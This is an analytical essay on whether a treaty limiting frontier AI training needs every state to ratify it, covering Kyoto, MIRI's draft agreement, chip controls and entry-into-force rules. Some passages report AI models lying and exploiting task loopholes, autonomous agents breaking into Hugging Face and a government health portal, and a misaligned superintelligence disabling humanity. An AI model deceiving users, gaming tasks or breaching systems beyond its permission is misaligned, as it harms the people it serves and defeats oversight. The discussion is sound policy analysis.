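The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States in 2005, although neither condition held. Its members could not keep the benefits of a more stable climate for themselves, and they could not achieve most of those benefits while so many large emitters had no targets. They also had no practical way to penalize countries that stayed out. Barrett had warned in 1999 that trade restrictions would have to cover almost everything, because producing any good or service causes greenhouse gas emissions, and that restrictions this broad could threaten the world trading system.

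Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia refused new targets for the period after 2012. The countries that kept their targets generally met them, but by 2012 the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50 percent higher than in 1990. The American refusal was only part of the reason, since the Protocol set no limits for developing countries, where emissions were growing fastest. The willing states had overcome the legal obstacle but had not got most of what they wanted.

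Barrett also thought a border charge was impractical because it would be virtually impossible to calculate the emissions behind every traded good. The European Union has since partly avoided this problem by limiting its carbon charge on imports, whose main phase began in January 2026, to a few products, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. The charge gives producers of those goods a reason to cut their emissions, but it puts little pressure on the governments of countries that mainly export other things.

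## Whether a limit on frontier AI training needs every state

The Kyoto Protocol's members went ahead without the United States and still restrained some emissions. Some supporters of a limit on frontier AI training think it would achieve far less if it left out even one capable country, because a single dangerous system could harm people everywhere. They conclude that the limit must apply wherever anyone could train such a system. Even if they are right, that does not mean every state must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

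### Coverage and ratification

A limit covers a country if something reliably prevents dangerous training there. A treaty might do that, but so might a national law, a lack of chips or a foreign supplier's refusal to sell them. A universal ratification rule only determines when the treaty's legal duties begin.

Suppose twelve of the United Nations' 193 members have enough chips for a dangerous training run, or could soon get them. A treaty among those twelve would cover every state capable of such a run, now or soon, whether or not the other 181 ever ratified. If each state independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, there would be a 54% chance that all twelve ratified and about a one in 20,000 chance that all 193 did.

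A rule that required every state to ratify could also leave out Taiwan, where TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is based. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) either, but the agency's inspectors have checked its nuclear facilities for decades under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Even a government that ratifies may train frontier AI in secret, or fail to notice a company that does.

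A treaty doesn't take effect for any state until every required state has ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years have the most reason to want a limit that covers every state, but also the most reason to let it take effect before every state has joined.

The best-known proposal for a worldwide halt does not require universal ratification. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) says that an effective halt "must extend to all countries", but it proposes starting with a coalition led by the United States and China and adding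 other countries over time.

The argument that every capable state must join needs three premises. The first is that a sufficiently dangerous system would harm everyone, wherever its developers were. The second is that a country outside the agreement could build one in the relevant time. The third is that only membership would stop that country from building it. The first two premises support a limit that covers every capable state, but the third is needed to show that each of those states must be a member. Even if all three are true, they do not show that the states that join early should wait for the rest before applying the limit.

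### Whether the harm would reach everyone

Scher and colleagues argue for the first premise from the way developers make AI systems. A model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can read its goals from its parameters or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, even though their developers try to prevent this. A system far more capable than people, with goals its developers did not intend, might disable humanity to keep people from building a rival, or destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing something else. If so, people in every country would be at risk, including those whose governments had banned such systems.

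*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for an international treaty, makes the more modest claim that a government may be unable to protect its own citizens without cooperating with others, because the effects of misuse or loss of control can cross borders. Incidents in 2026 support this claim. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had breached an Australian government health data portal. These incidents were far less severe than extinction, so they are weak evidence for the stronger claim.

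Many specialists doubt that claim. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a large share, but about six in ten put the chance lower. Neither group has a record that can be checked, because nothing like this has ever happened.

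Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks politicians are losing control of the companies that make AI and mistake this for losing control of the technology. He told reporters that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. If Spielkamp is right, most of the danger comes from a few companies that two jurisdictions can already act against, and universal coverage is unnecessary.

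Even if the harm would be global, a limit that covers only some countries can still be very valuable. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. A limit that prevented catastrophes in nine of them would cut that chance to 5%.

Scher and colleagues instead expect development to continue until somebody succeeds, so a gap in coverage only changes who succeeds and when. On this view, partial coverage delays that success. The value of the delay depends on its length and on whether researchers can use it to make the eventual system safe.

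### Six months, or a couple of years

The second premise starts from the fact that several countries have capable AI developers. The textbook chapter *International Governance* gives this as a reason why national rules cannot be enough, since strict American rules would not bind developers elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would catch up in "a couple of years". They give both estimates in a single sentence, with one citation and no calculation.

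Both figures measure how far the followers trail the leaders. Estimating how long an agreement would delay a dangerous system also requires an assumption about the followers' speed. Suppose American developers stop when they are three years from building such a system. A Chinese developer six months behind and moving at the same speed would build it in three and a half years, so the pause would delay it by six months. If China stops too, and the next developer needs two years to reach today's frontier, that developer would need three more years at the leaders' speed, and the agreement would delay the system by two years. At half that speed, it would need six more years, and the delay would be five years.

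Followers might well slow down if the leaders stopped. They learn from the leaders' published research, train on the output of the leaders' models and hire the leaders' staff, and they would lose much of this. But researchers and investors could also move to whichever country was still building. MIRI's figures could therefore be wrong in either direction, and Scher and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how far the current frontier is from superintelligence.

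American assessments of China's position in 2026 were mixed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. In the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. These statements are compatible, because a company can build a good model with chips its own country cannot make. Bessent was also defending American chip restrictions, which gave him a reason to stress China's lag in chipmaking.

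A newcomer can build on models that others have already trained. Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, and anyone can download them and train the model further. Two such models are DeepSeek-R1, from China, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, respectively. A treaty could stop future releases, but it could not recall the copies people already have.

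### How falling compute lengthens the list

Better algorithms and data let developers get the same capability from less training compute, so more states become able to break a limit even if nobody builds another data centre.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, so this example uses 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the EU's AI Act. An H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in a real training run. At half that rate, one chip completes about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run would need about 257,000 chips. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so the chips would cost roughly $8 billion. The table assumes that the compute needed for the same capability halves every year.

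| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 257,000 | $8 billion |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 64,000 | $2 billion |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | $500 million |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | $126 million |

Buildings, electricity and skilled staff would add to these costs, and faster chips would reduce them. With slower improvement, costs would still fall, but over a longer period. At the start, only a handful of countries could acquire the chips needed. After six years, most governments and many companies could afford them, if someone would sell to them.

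The number of countries a limit must cover therefore depends on how long it lasts. A two-year limit might need to cover only the countries that have leading developers today. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and over that period more and more countries would need to be covered unless the agreement also slowed research into better algorithms, as they propose. Inspectors would find it much harder to check for such research than to check the location of chips, since a few people can do it with modest equipment.

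If a treaty limiting frontier AI training named the states that had to ratify it, a short list would soon omit countries that mattered. Listing every state that might matter in ten years would give vetoes to governments that could not yet train a frontier model, and waiting for them to ratify would use up the period when only a few states needed to be covered. The drafters of the nuclear test ban chose a long list, and the treaty is still not in force.

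### Whether only membership would stop an outsider

Most countries cannot make advanced chips and have to import them, so suppliers can limit training in a country that has agreed to nothing. The United States did something similar in November 2026 with a rule that required licences for shipments of advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule, which exempted companies based in the United States, was meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in those countries' data centres, and it applied without any of the five having to ratify it.

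The rule also shows how such controls can have gaps. The United States had restricted chip sales to China for years before it addressed the use of those chips by Chinese companies abroad. Restrictions also encourage the targeted country to make its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy with a licence, as it tried to build up its own industry. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule.

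Scher and colleagues expect that a determined American and Chinese coalition could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions as a fallback. If a country still refused, they think the coalition could suppress its AI development enough to remove the danger. That would be plausible against a small importer of chips, but doing it to a nuclear-armed state with its own chips could start a war, so a threat to do so would be hard to believe.

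States outside the treaty are also harder to monitor, because they have no duty under it to allow the data centre inspections that members can agree to. The coalition would have to rely on satellites, power consumption, purchase records and spies. These might reveal a site with 257,000 chips, but probably not one with 4,000.

The third premise is therefore false for many countries today and largely true for the United States and China. Both have leading developers, and neither would stop just because the other states told it to. How quickly the premise becomes true of more countries depends on how fast chips spread and how fast the amount of compute those countries need falls.

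### Which states could hold out

A state can frustrate a limit without training anything itself, by supplying those who do.

| State or territory | What it controls | How it could hold out | Whether the others could manage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading developers, and the design and export of most advanced AI chips | Keep training, or keep selling chips to non-parties | No |
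| China | The closest rival developers, and a growing chip industry | Keep training, or supply non-parties with chips and models | Probably only for months, on MIRI's estimate |
| Taiwan and South Korea | Factories for advanced processors and for the memory that goes with them | Sell to non-parties | For a while, because buyers could not quickly replace them |
| Netherlands and Japan | Machines and materials for making chips | Equip chip factories in non-parties | For some years, because new factories take time |
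| Hosts of large data centres, such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates | Installed chips, electricity and sites | Rent computing power to foreign developers | Yes, if suppliers cut off new chips and somebody watches the installed ones |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. If the Netherlands stayed outside a limit and let ASML sell to anyone, other non-parties could begin to build a chip supply that the treaty's members did not control. This would not produce a dangerous model right away, so a Dutch refusal would do little damage to a two-year halt but a great deal to a twenty-year one. The Netherlands could ask for compensation for lost sales, which would probably be small compared with what the members had at stake.

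Individual host countries have less bargaining power because they depend on imported chips and developers can rent elsewhere. That competition also gives each host a reason to stay out of the agreement. If Malaysia joined and stopped renting chips for forbidden training, a neighbour that had not joined could take its customers. Barrett described this kind of leakage in the trade in ozone-destroying chemicals. The Montreal Protocol dealt with it by banning trade with non-parties, and a similar ban would work here as long as the states that make the chips were members.

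How the United States and China would behave depends largely on what each expects to happen without a treaty. If Washington believes that it will win the race and control what it builds, it expects to do well without one, and no concession that other states would be willing to offer would make it join. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese government that expects to catch up would reason similarly. If both governments instead believed that nobody could control the resulting AI, each would expect to lose without a treaty even if it won the race. That shared interest would make a demanding ratification threshold workable. Disagreement about whether anyone could control such AI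 is therefore the main obstacle to getting the two most important ratifications.

### What governments have signed

Governments adopted several texts on AI in 2025 and 2026. None of them limits training.

| Date | Text or body | Who took part | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About sixty countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | No |
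| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI | 35 of the 85 states at the summit, without the United States and China | No |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organisation | Its founding members; China had proposed it a year earlier | Its own rules can bind members only |
| September 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders at its launch, none from the United States or China | No |
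| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | No |
| November 2026 | US–China understanding on military AI | The two governments | No |

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, saying that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Neither Britain nor the United States faced consequences for refusing, and none of the declarations in the table penalized countries for staying out. A country that does not join the World AI Cooperation Organisation gives up a vote in it. China presented the organisation mainly as a forum for cooperation and for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, so membership is a poor guide to which countries would accept a limit on training.

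The September call comes closest to a plan for supervision. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched it on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also invites UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

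The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of the Netherlands and Singapore and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, and all three countries are on the map of possible holdouts. Their support is useful because a limit would depend on controlling Dutch machines and Gulf data centres as well as on American restraint. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency and specifies no technical thresholds. A government could sign it without deciding whether it would ever refuse a sale.

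*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. This declaration is separate from the one the United States and Britain refused to sign there in 2025.

The United States and China have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official versions, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology. Before the November summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange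 methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xi was less specific in the Chinese account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), calling for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. China also promised more cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

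If Bessent's account is accurate, the two countries agreed with each other in November to something close to what they had declined to sign with 35 other states in February. Each may care mainly about what the other does, which would favour a treaty that takes effect once those two have ratified. An understanding between two presidents, with no published terms and no inspectors, may also have been easier to accept than a declaration. The chip rule took effect the day the two presidents met, so neither side was acting as if their rivalry over AI had eased.

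Most of the details of the incident channel still had to be worked out. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the summit that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Even so, enforcing a training limit would require much the same domestic reporting rules, and either country could introduce them without waiting for any other state.

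## How draft AI treaties deal with states that refuse

Researchers have gone further than governments by drafting treaties that would limit AI training. The most detailed is the draft that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Several of its fifteen articles deal with states that stay out, cheat or leave. Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an illustration and describe most of its numbers as guesses, so a missing clause matters less than it would in a text that governments were about to sign.

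### A ban with no participation threshold

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could hardly break the ban using a group of chips too small to declare.

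Several clauses set dates relative to the treaty's entry into force. For example, members have 120 days to gather their chips into declared facilities, and the first review conference meets after three years. But no article specifies how many states, or which ones, must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. If governments signed the text as it stands, the default in Article 24(2) of the Vienna Convention would apply, and every state that had negotiated the treaty would have to ratify it. Although the treaty is meant to start with two countries, it would need 193 ratifications if all the members of the United Nations took part in the negotiations, and only two if the United States and China negotiated alone.

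In an appendix to their proposal, Scher and colleagues sketch a possible sequence that begins with the United States and China. The two countries' leaders first issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries then set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. They conclude the full agreement with other states only after testing inspection methods on each other. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second step. If either country refuses to take the next step, the earlier ones can stay in place.

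### What staying out or leaving would cost

| | A state that joins | A state that stays out | A state that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Members may normally sell to it | Members normally refuse to sell | Members normally refuse to sell |
| Chip-making machines | Each sale needs American and Chinese consent | Members normally refuse to sell | It must give up or disable those it has |
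| Large groups of chips it already owns | It keeps them, under inspection | It keeps them, without inspection | It must give them up or disable them |
| Amendments | It can recommend them | It has no role | It has no role |
| Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Possible if it pursues forbidden AI | Possible if it pursues forbidden AI | Possible if it pursues forbidden AI |

Like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties, the chip embargo punishes outsiders and helps keep them from undermining the members' own restraint. It would affect more than AI, because members would need authorisation to sell a non-party any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one, which includes the processors in modern phones. A non-party could still rent computing power from inspected data centres in member countries, so a government that only wanted its citizens to be able to use AI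 would lose less by staying out than one that wanted its own AI industry. Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off rentals too.

The rule for chip-making machines is stricter, because a country could join, build up a chip industry with imported equipment and then leave. This matters for China's decision to join. As a member, it could normally buy American AI chips if it accepted inspection, but the United States could still veto its purchases of chip-making machines.

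A member may leave on almost the same grounds as under the test ban treaty, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of six. In that time it must also hand over its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in older treaties. They want to avoid a repeat of what happened with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

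The exit clause could also discourage states from joining. A country that imports its chips has little reason to object, since it would lose its supply by staying out anyway. But a country with its own chip factories would be promising to dismantle them if it ever withdrew. If that country were China or the United States, it is hard to see who would enforce the promise. Scher and colleagues suggest technical solutions, such as switches that let each of the two countries permanently shut off the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Developers would still have to build reliable versions.

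### A council of two

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Every council decision would have to be unanimous, including amendments, which would then take effect for all parties. The other parties could recommend changes, and the council would have to invite them to a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Any training run above 10²² FLOP, in any member country, would also need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

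This arrangement prevents holdouts after the treaty takes effect, because no third country can block an amendment. The council could lower the limit quickly if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous. But India or France would join without knowing what rules it might later have to obey. This is lawful if a state accepts the amendment procedure when it joins, since the Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own. One of the United States' objections to the 1982 seabed rules was that they could be amended without its consent.

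Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects which countries have power over AI, and that fewer vetoes let the rules keep up with the technology. They expect the council to grow, leave its membership to the negotiators, and concede that other powerful states will join only if joining suits their interests. This is a good argument about speed, but it does little to reassure a government worried about the rules that the United States and China might impose on it later.

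Such a government would probably ask for a seat on the council, which is a large concession because every seat carries a veto. If the council admitted five more members, seven governments could each block a reduction in the training limit. The two founders could instead let a member reject any amendment that increased its duties, but that member could then keep training at the old limit. Offering money or a guaranteed supply of chips would damage the treaty less.

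The founders, China and the United States, would also have more protection from inspection than any other country. Any member can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it unanimously, so as the draft is worded, each founder could block an inspection of its own territory. Their intelligence services would have to make up for the blocked inspections, and the draft gives both countries access to everything the treaty's technical body learns.

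### Force against a state that has agreed to nothing

Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or about to do so. These actions could include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that uses force must keep it proportionate, publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for overthrowing a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action.

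Only the members make that promise. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, the draft could not bind a non-party, so a non-party would keep all its rights against attack. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over any conflicting treaty. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

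Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that superintelligence would threaten every country so quickly and on such a scale that states may have to defend themselves before anyone builds it. But training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend it to a technology that another country is still developing. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, claiming self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

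Their other reply is that states take such action whatever a treaty's terms. They cite the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that other agreements leave the threat of force implicit, and that stating it deters more effectively and allows the text to limit abuse. These cases are evidence that powerful states will attack a weaker state's programme, but not that such attacks are lawful. Also, neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to respond with.

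A nuclear-armed holdout is much more dangerous. Suppose the coalition's leaders think a rival's training run has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and that bombing its data centres has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war. Whether they would attack depends on how much worse they consider extinction than a war that some people would survive, and the rival cannot know how they weigh the two. If the rival shared their 10% estimate, it would probably not be training the model. The coalition therefore most needs its threat to deter a government that thinks the danger is small, but that government is also the most likely to think the coalition is bluffing.

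Scher and colleagues want to keep force available against governments that refuse, though they rely more on persuasion because they expect leaders who understand the danger to support a halt. If they are right, force would rarely be necessary, but if persuasion fails, the draft has no safe way to stop a nuclear-armed state that can make its own chips.

The Security Council could provide a lawful alternative by ordering every country to stop such training and authorising force against any that refused. This would require the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each to agree or abstain. Refusing to sell chips raises fewer legal difficulties because states have no general duty to supply one another, although an embargo might break some states' trade commitments.

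### Other designs

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement limiting training compute, while a few states with much weaker but not negligible AI industries do not. Finke considers this pessimistic and thinks pressure from the signatories would probably bring in every state able to host frontier AI development. Finke also assumes that the signatories cannot shut down one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

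A signatory could withdraw on four months' notice, a period Finke derives from the time it takes to build a data centre. Suppose an outsider that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Data from Epoch AI, a research institute, suggest that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt data centre would take 12. A signatory that gave notice when construction began could train again by the time even the fastest builder had finished. This assumes that the signatory notices the construction at once and that builders do not get faster.

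Under the MIRI draft, the same signatory would have to give up its chips and wait 12 months, so the outsider could have eight months to train without competition. The two notice periods differ because Scher and colleagues want members to stop the outsider, whereas Finke wants them to be able to stay ahead of it. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up. A holdout too weak to block the treaty can therefore still weaken the terms for everyone who joins.

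In Finke's plan, the limit lasts for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing it. The parties must then agree on those conditions. If they cannot, they may extend the limit for two years or let it end. This moves the problem of unanimity from the start of the treaty to its renewal. NATO has 32 members, so 33 governments would have to agree. If each independently had a 95% chance of accepting the conditions, the chance that all would accept them would be 18%. A state that wanted to resume training could refuse both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests the treaty could name a smaller group of signatories who could agree to move to the next phase without the rest.

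The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require less of states when they join than a ban would. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold and examine any model above it. Developers would pause only if an institute found an unacceptable risk. A government that thinks AI is safe should find this easier to accept, because it would expect its own companies to pass. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective, but they do not propose a rule for its entry into force.

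Under their design, a government could hold out later, when an institute tells the country's leading company to stop, because governments themselves would have to enforce the pause. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the most intrusive tests may be possible only for an institute in the developer's own country, since they require deep access and security clearance. An American institute would then judge American models, under pressure from a government that might not want unfavorable results. They think inspections by an international body could reduce suspicion between states, but the inspections would help only if that body could see the evidence.

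An earlier plan has no participation threshold. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or projects, as meeting common standards for overseeing AI. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Scholefield and colleagues add that, to be certified, a state would itself have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The plan's models include the bodies that oversee air safety and the fight against money laundering, according to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from GovAI, a British research centre.

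Certification can start with a few countries, so no state can stop the others by refusing to join, and each new member puts more pressure on the rest. It would work best against a country that exports a lot to certified markets and worst against one with a huge domestic market. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could meet the standards for its companies while its military trained models without restriction. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty should ideally cover military models too. The MIRI draft covers them, though it allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive sites.

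### One treaty under four entry rules

A hypothetical example can show how a treaty's entry rule affects a holdout. Suppose the world's AI chips have the computing power of 10 million H100s. The United States has 60% of that power, China 20%, ten other countries 2% each, and the other 181 members of the United Nations almost none. The treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and denies new chips to states that have not joined.

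The host, one of the ten medium-sized countries, imports its chips and rents them to foreign developers. Its 2% equals 200,000 H100s, which would cost about $6 billion at the 2025 price. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed used in the earlier 90-day example. At that speed, the chips would pass the treaty's limit in less than an hour and a half and reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure assumed earlier for a dangerous system, in about two months.

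| Entry rule | If the host refuses | If China refuses | If the United States refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 193 UN members must ratify | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |
| The twelve countries with large compute must ratify | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |
| Countries with 85% of world compute must ratify | In force, with up to 98% | Not in force, since the rest have 80% | Not in force, since the rest have 40% |
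| The United States and China must ratify, and others can join later | In force between the first two | Not in force | Not in force |

If every UN member had to ratify the treaty, a country hosting AI chips could demand far more than the chips are worth, because its refusal would block the treaty for everyone. A country with no data centres could do the same. If each of the 181 countries with almost no compute asked for just $1 billion, the total would be $181 billion. The treaty's limit would not apply while they bargained, so the United States and China could continue training.

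If the treaty requires ratification by twelve named states instead of all 193, the host is one of a few countries worth making concessions to. It could ask for compensation for lost rentals, a guaranteed supply of chips for permitted uses, or an exemption for its data centres. Compensation would do the others the least harm, since an exemption would attract every developer who wanted to avoid the limit. The host cannot demand too much, because the other eleven could write a new treaty without it and cut off its chip supply. But they would lose time, and the host's 200,000 chips would remain outside the treaty.

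How many countries belong on the list depends on the training limit. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to regulate training at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At the computing speed Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s could reach the lowest threshold in about 18 hours, so with that limit almost every country would belong on the list, compared with 44 on the test ban's.

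If a treaty requires ratifying states to have 85% of the world's compute, only a country with more than 15% can block it alone. The United States and China can, but the host cannot. Eight of the ten medium-sized countries could block it together, since they have 16%. If seven of them refused first, the remaining countries would have 86%. If the host was among those remaining, its refusal would then block the treaty, and it could bargain as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol.

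Negotiators would have to choose the percentage carefully. At 99%, each of the twelve would have a veto. At 75%, the treaty could take effect without China, and the United States would have to stop training while its closest rival carried on. The Senate would probably not accept that risk. The parties would also need to agree on a count of chips before inspections began. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether they can find those with 1,000. Like Kyoto, the treaty would need to fix the shares on a particular date, so that no country could buy chips to gain a veto.

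**The United States and China first.** The host can no longer block the treaty, so the members would pay it no more than its own membership is worth to them. The host would also lose more each year by staying out, because it couldn't replace its chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to last only a few years. But the members can't wait for the chips to wear out if two months is enough to train a dangerous model. They would need to make an offer soon, such as steady payment for running permitted models on the chips, and be ready to impose sanctions if the host refused. The host therefore keeps some bargaining power under this rule, but it can bargain only over its own contribution, not the whole treaty.

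Under all four rules, the limit fails if China or the United States refuses. In return for joining, China could ask for time to catch up before the limit applied, or for an end to American chip controls, though the MIRI draft would already lift most of those for AI chips. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. A halt might preserve that gap because existing models could stay in use, so China could also demand access to the better American models.

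The United States could ask for even more. Its companies design most AI chips, so it would have much less to fear from an embargo than the host would. It might insist on a higher limit, exemptions for its armed forces or a promise that China would not expand its chip industry. If the other countries went ahead without it, they would cover at most 40% of the world's compute, and China would have little reason to join them.

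For an AI treaty, starting with the United States and China works best because it gives vetoes only to the two countries whose refusal would ruin the limit anyway. The 85% rule gives them the same vetoes and requires a few more countries to join at the start, but it depends on a count that nobody can yet verify. If several other countries had chips and developers close to China's, a treaty between only the United States and China would be much less effective, and a longer list of required members would be easier to justify.

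### If ratification takes too long

Even two ratifications could take years, and the American one would normally need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A fixed limit would become weaker during that time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. After seven years, roughly the time the Kyoto Protocol took to enter into force, the equivalent would be 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft allows the head of its technical body to change the limit for 30 days without waiting for the council, but nobody would hold that post until the treaty was in force.

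Some specialists conclude that governments should not count on a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe several who expect great-power rivalry and slow negotiation and ratification to rule one out in the near future. These specialists prefer to build on voluntary standards, summits and existing organisations. This approach gives no one a veto, but a company or country that wanted to train a dangerous model could ignore these measures.

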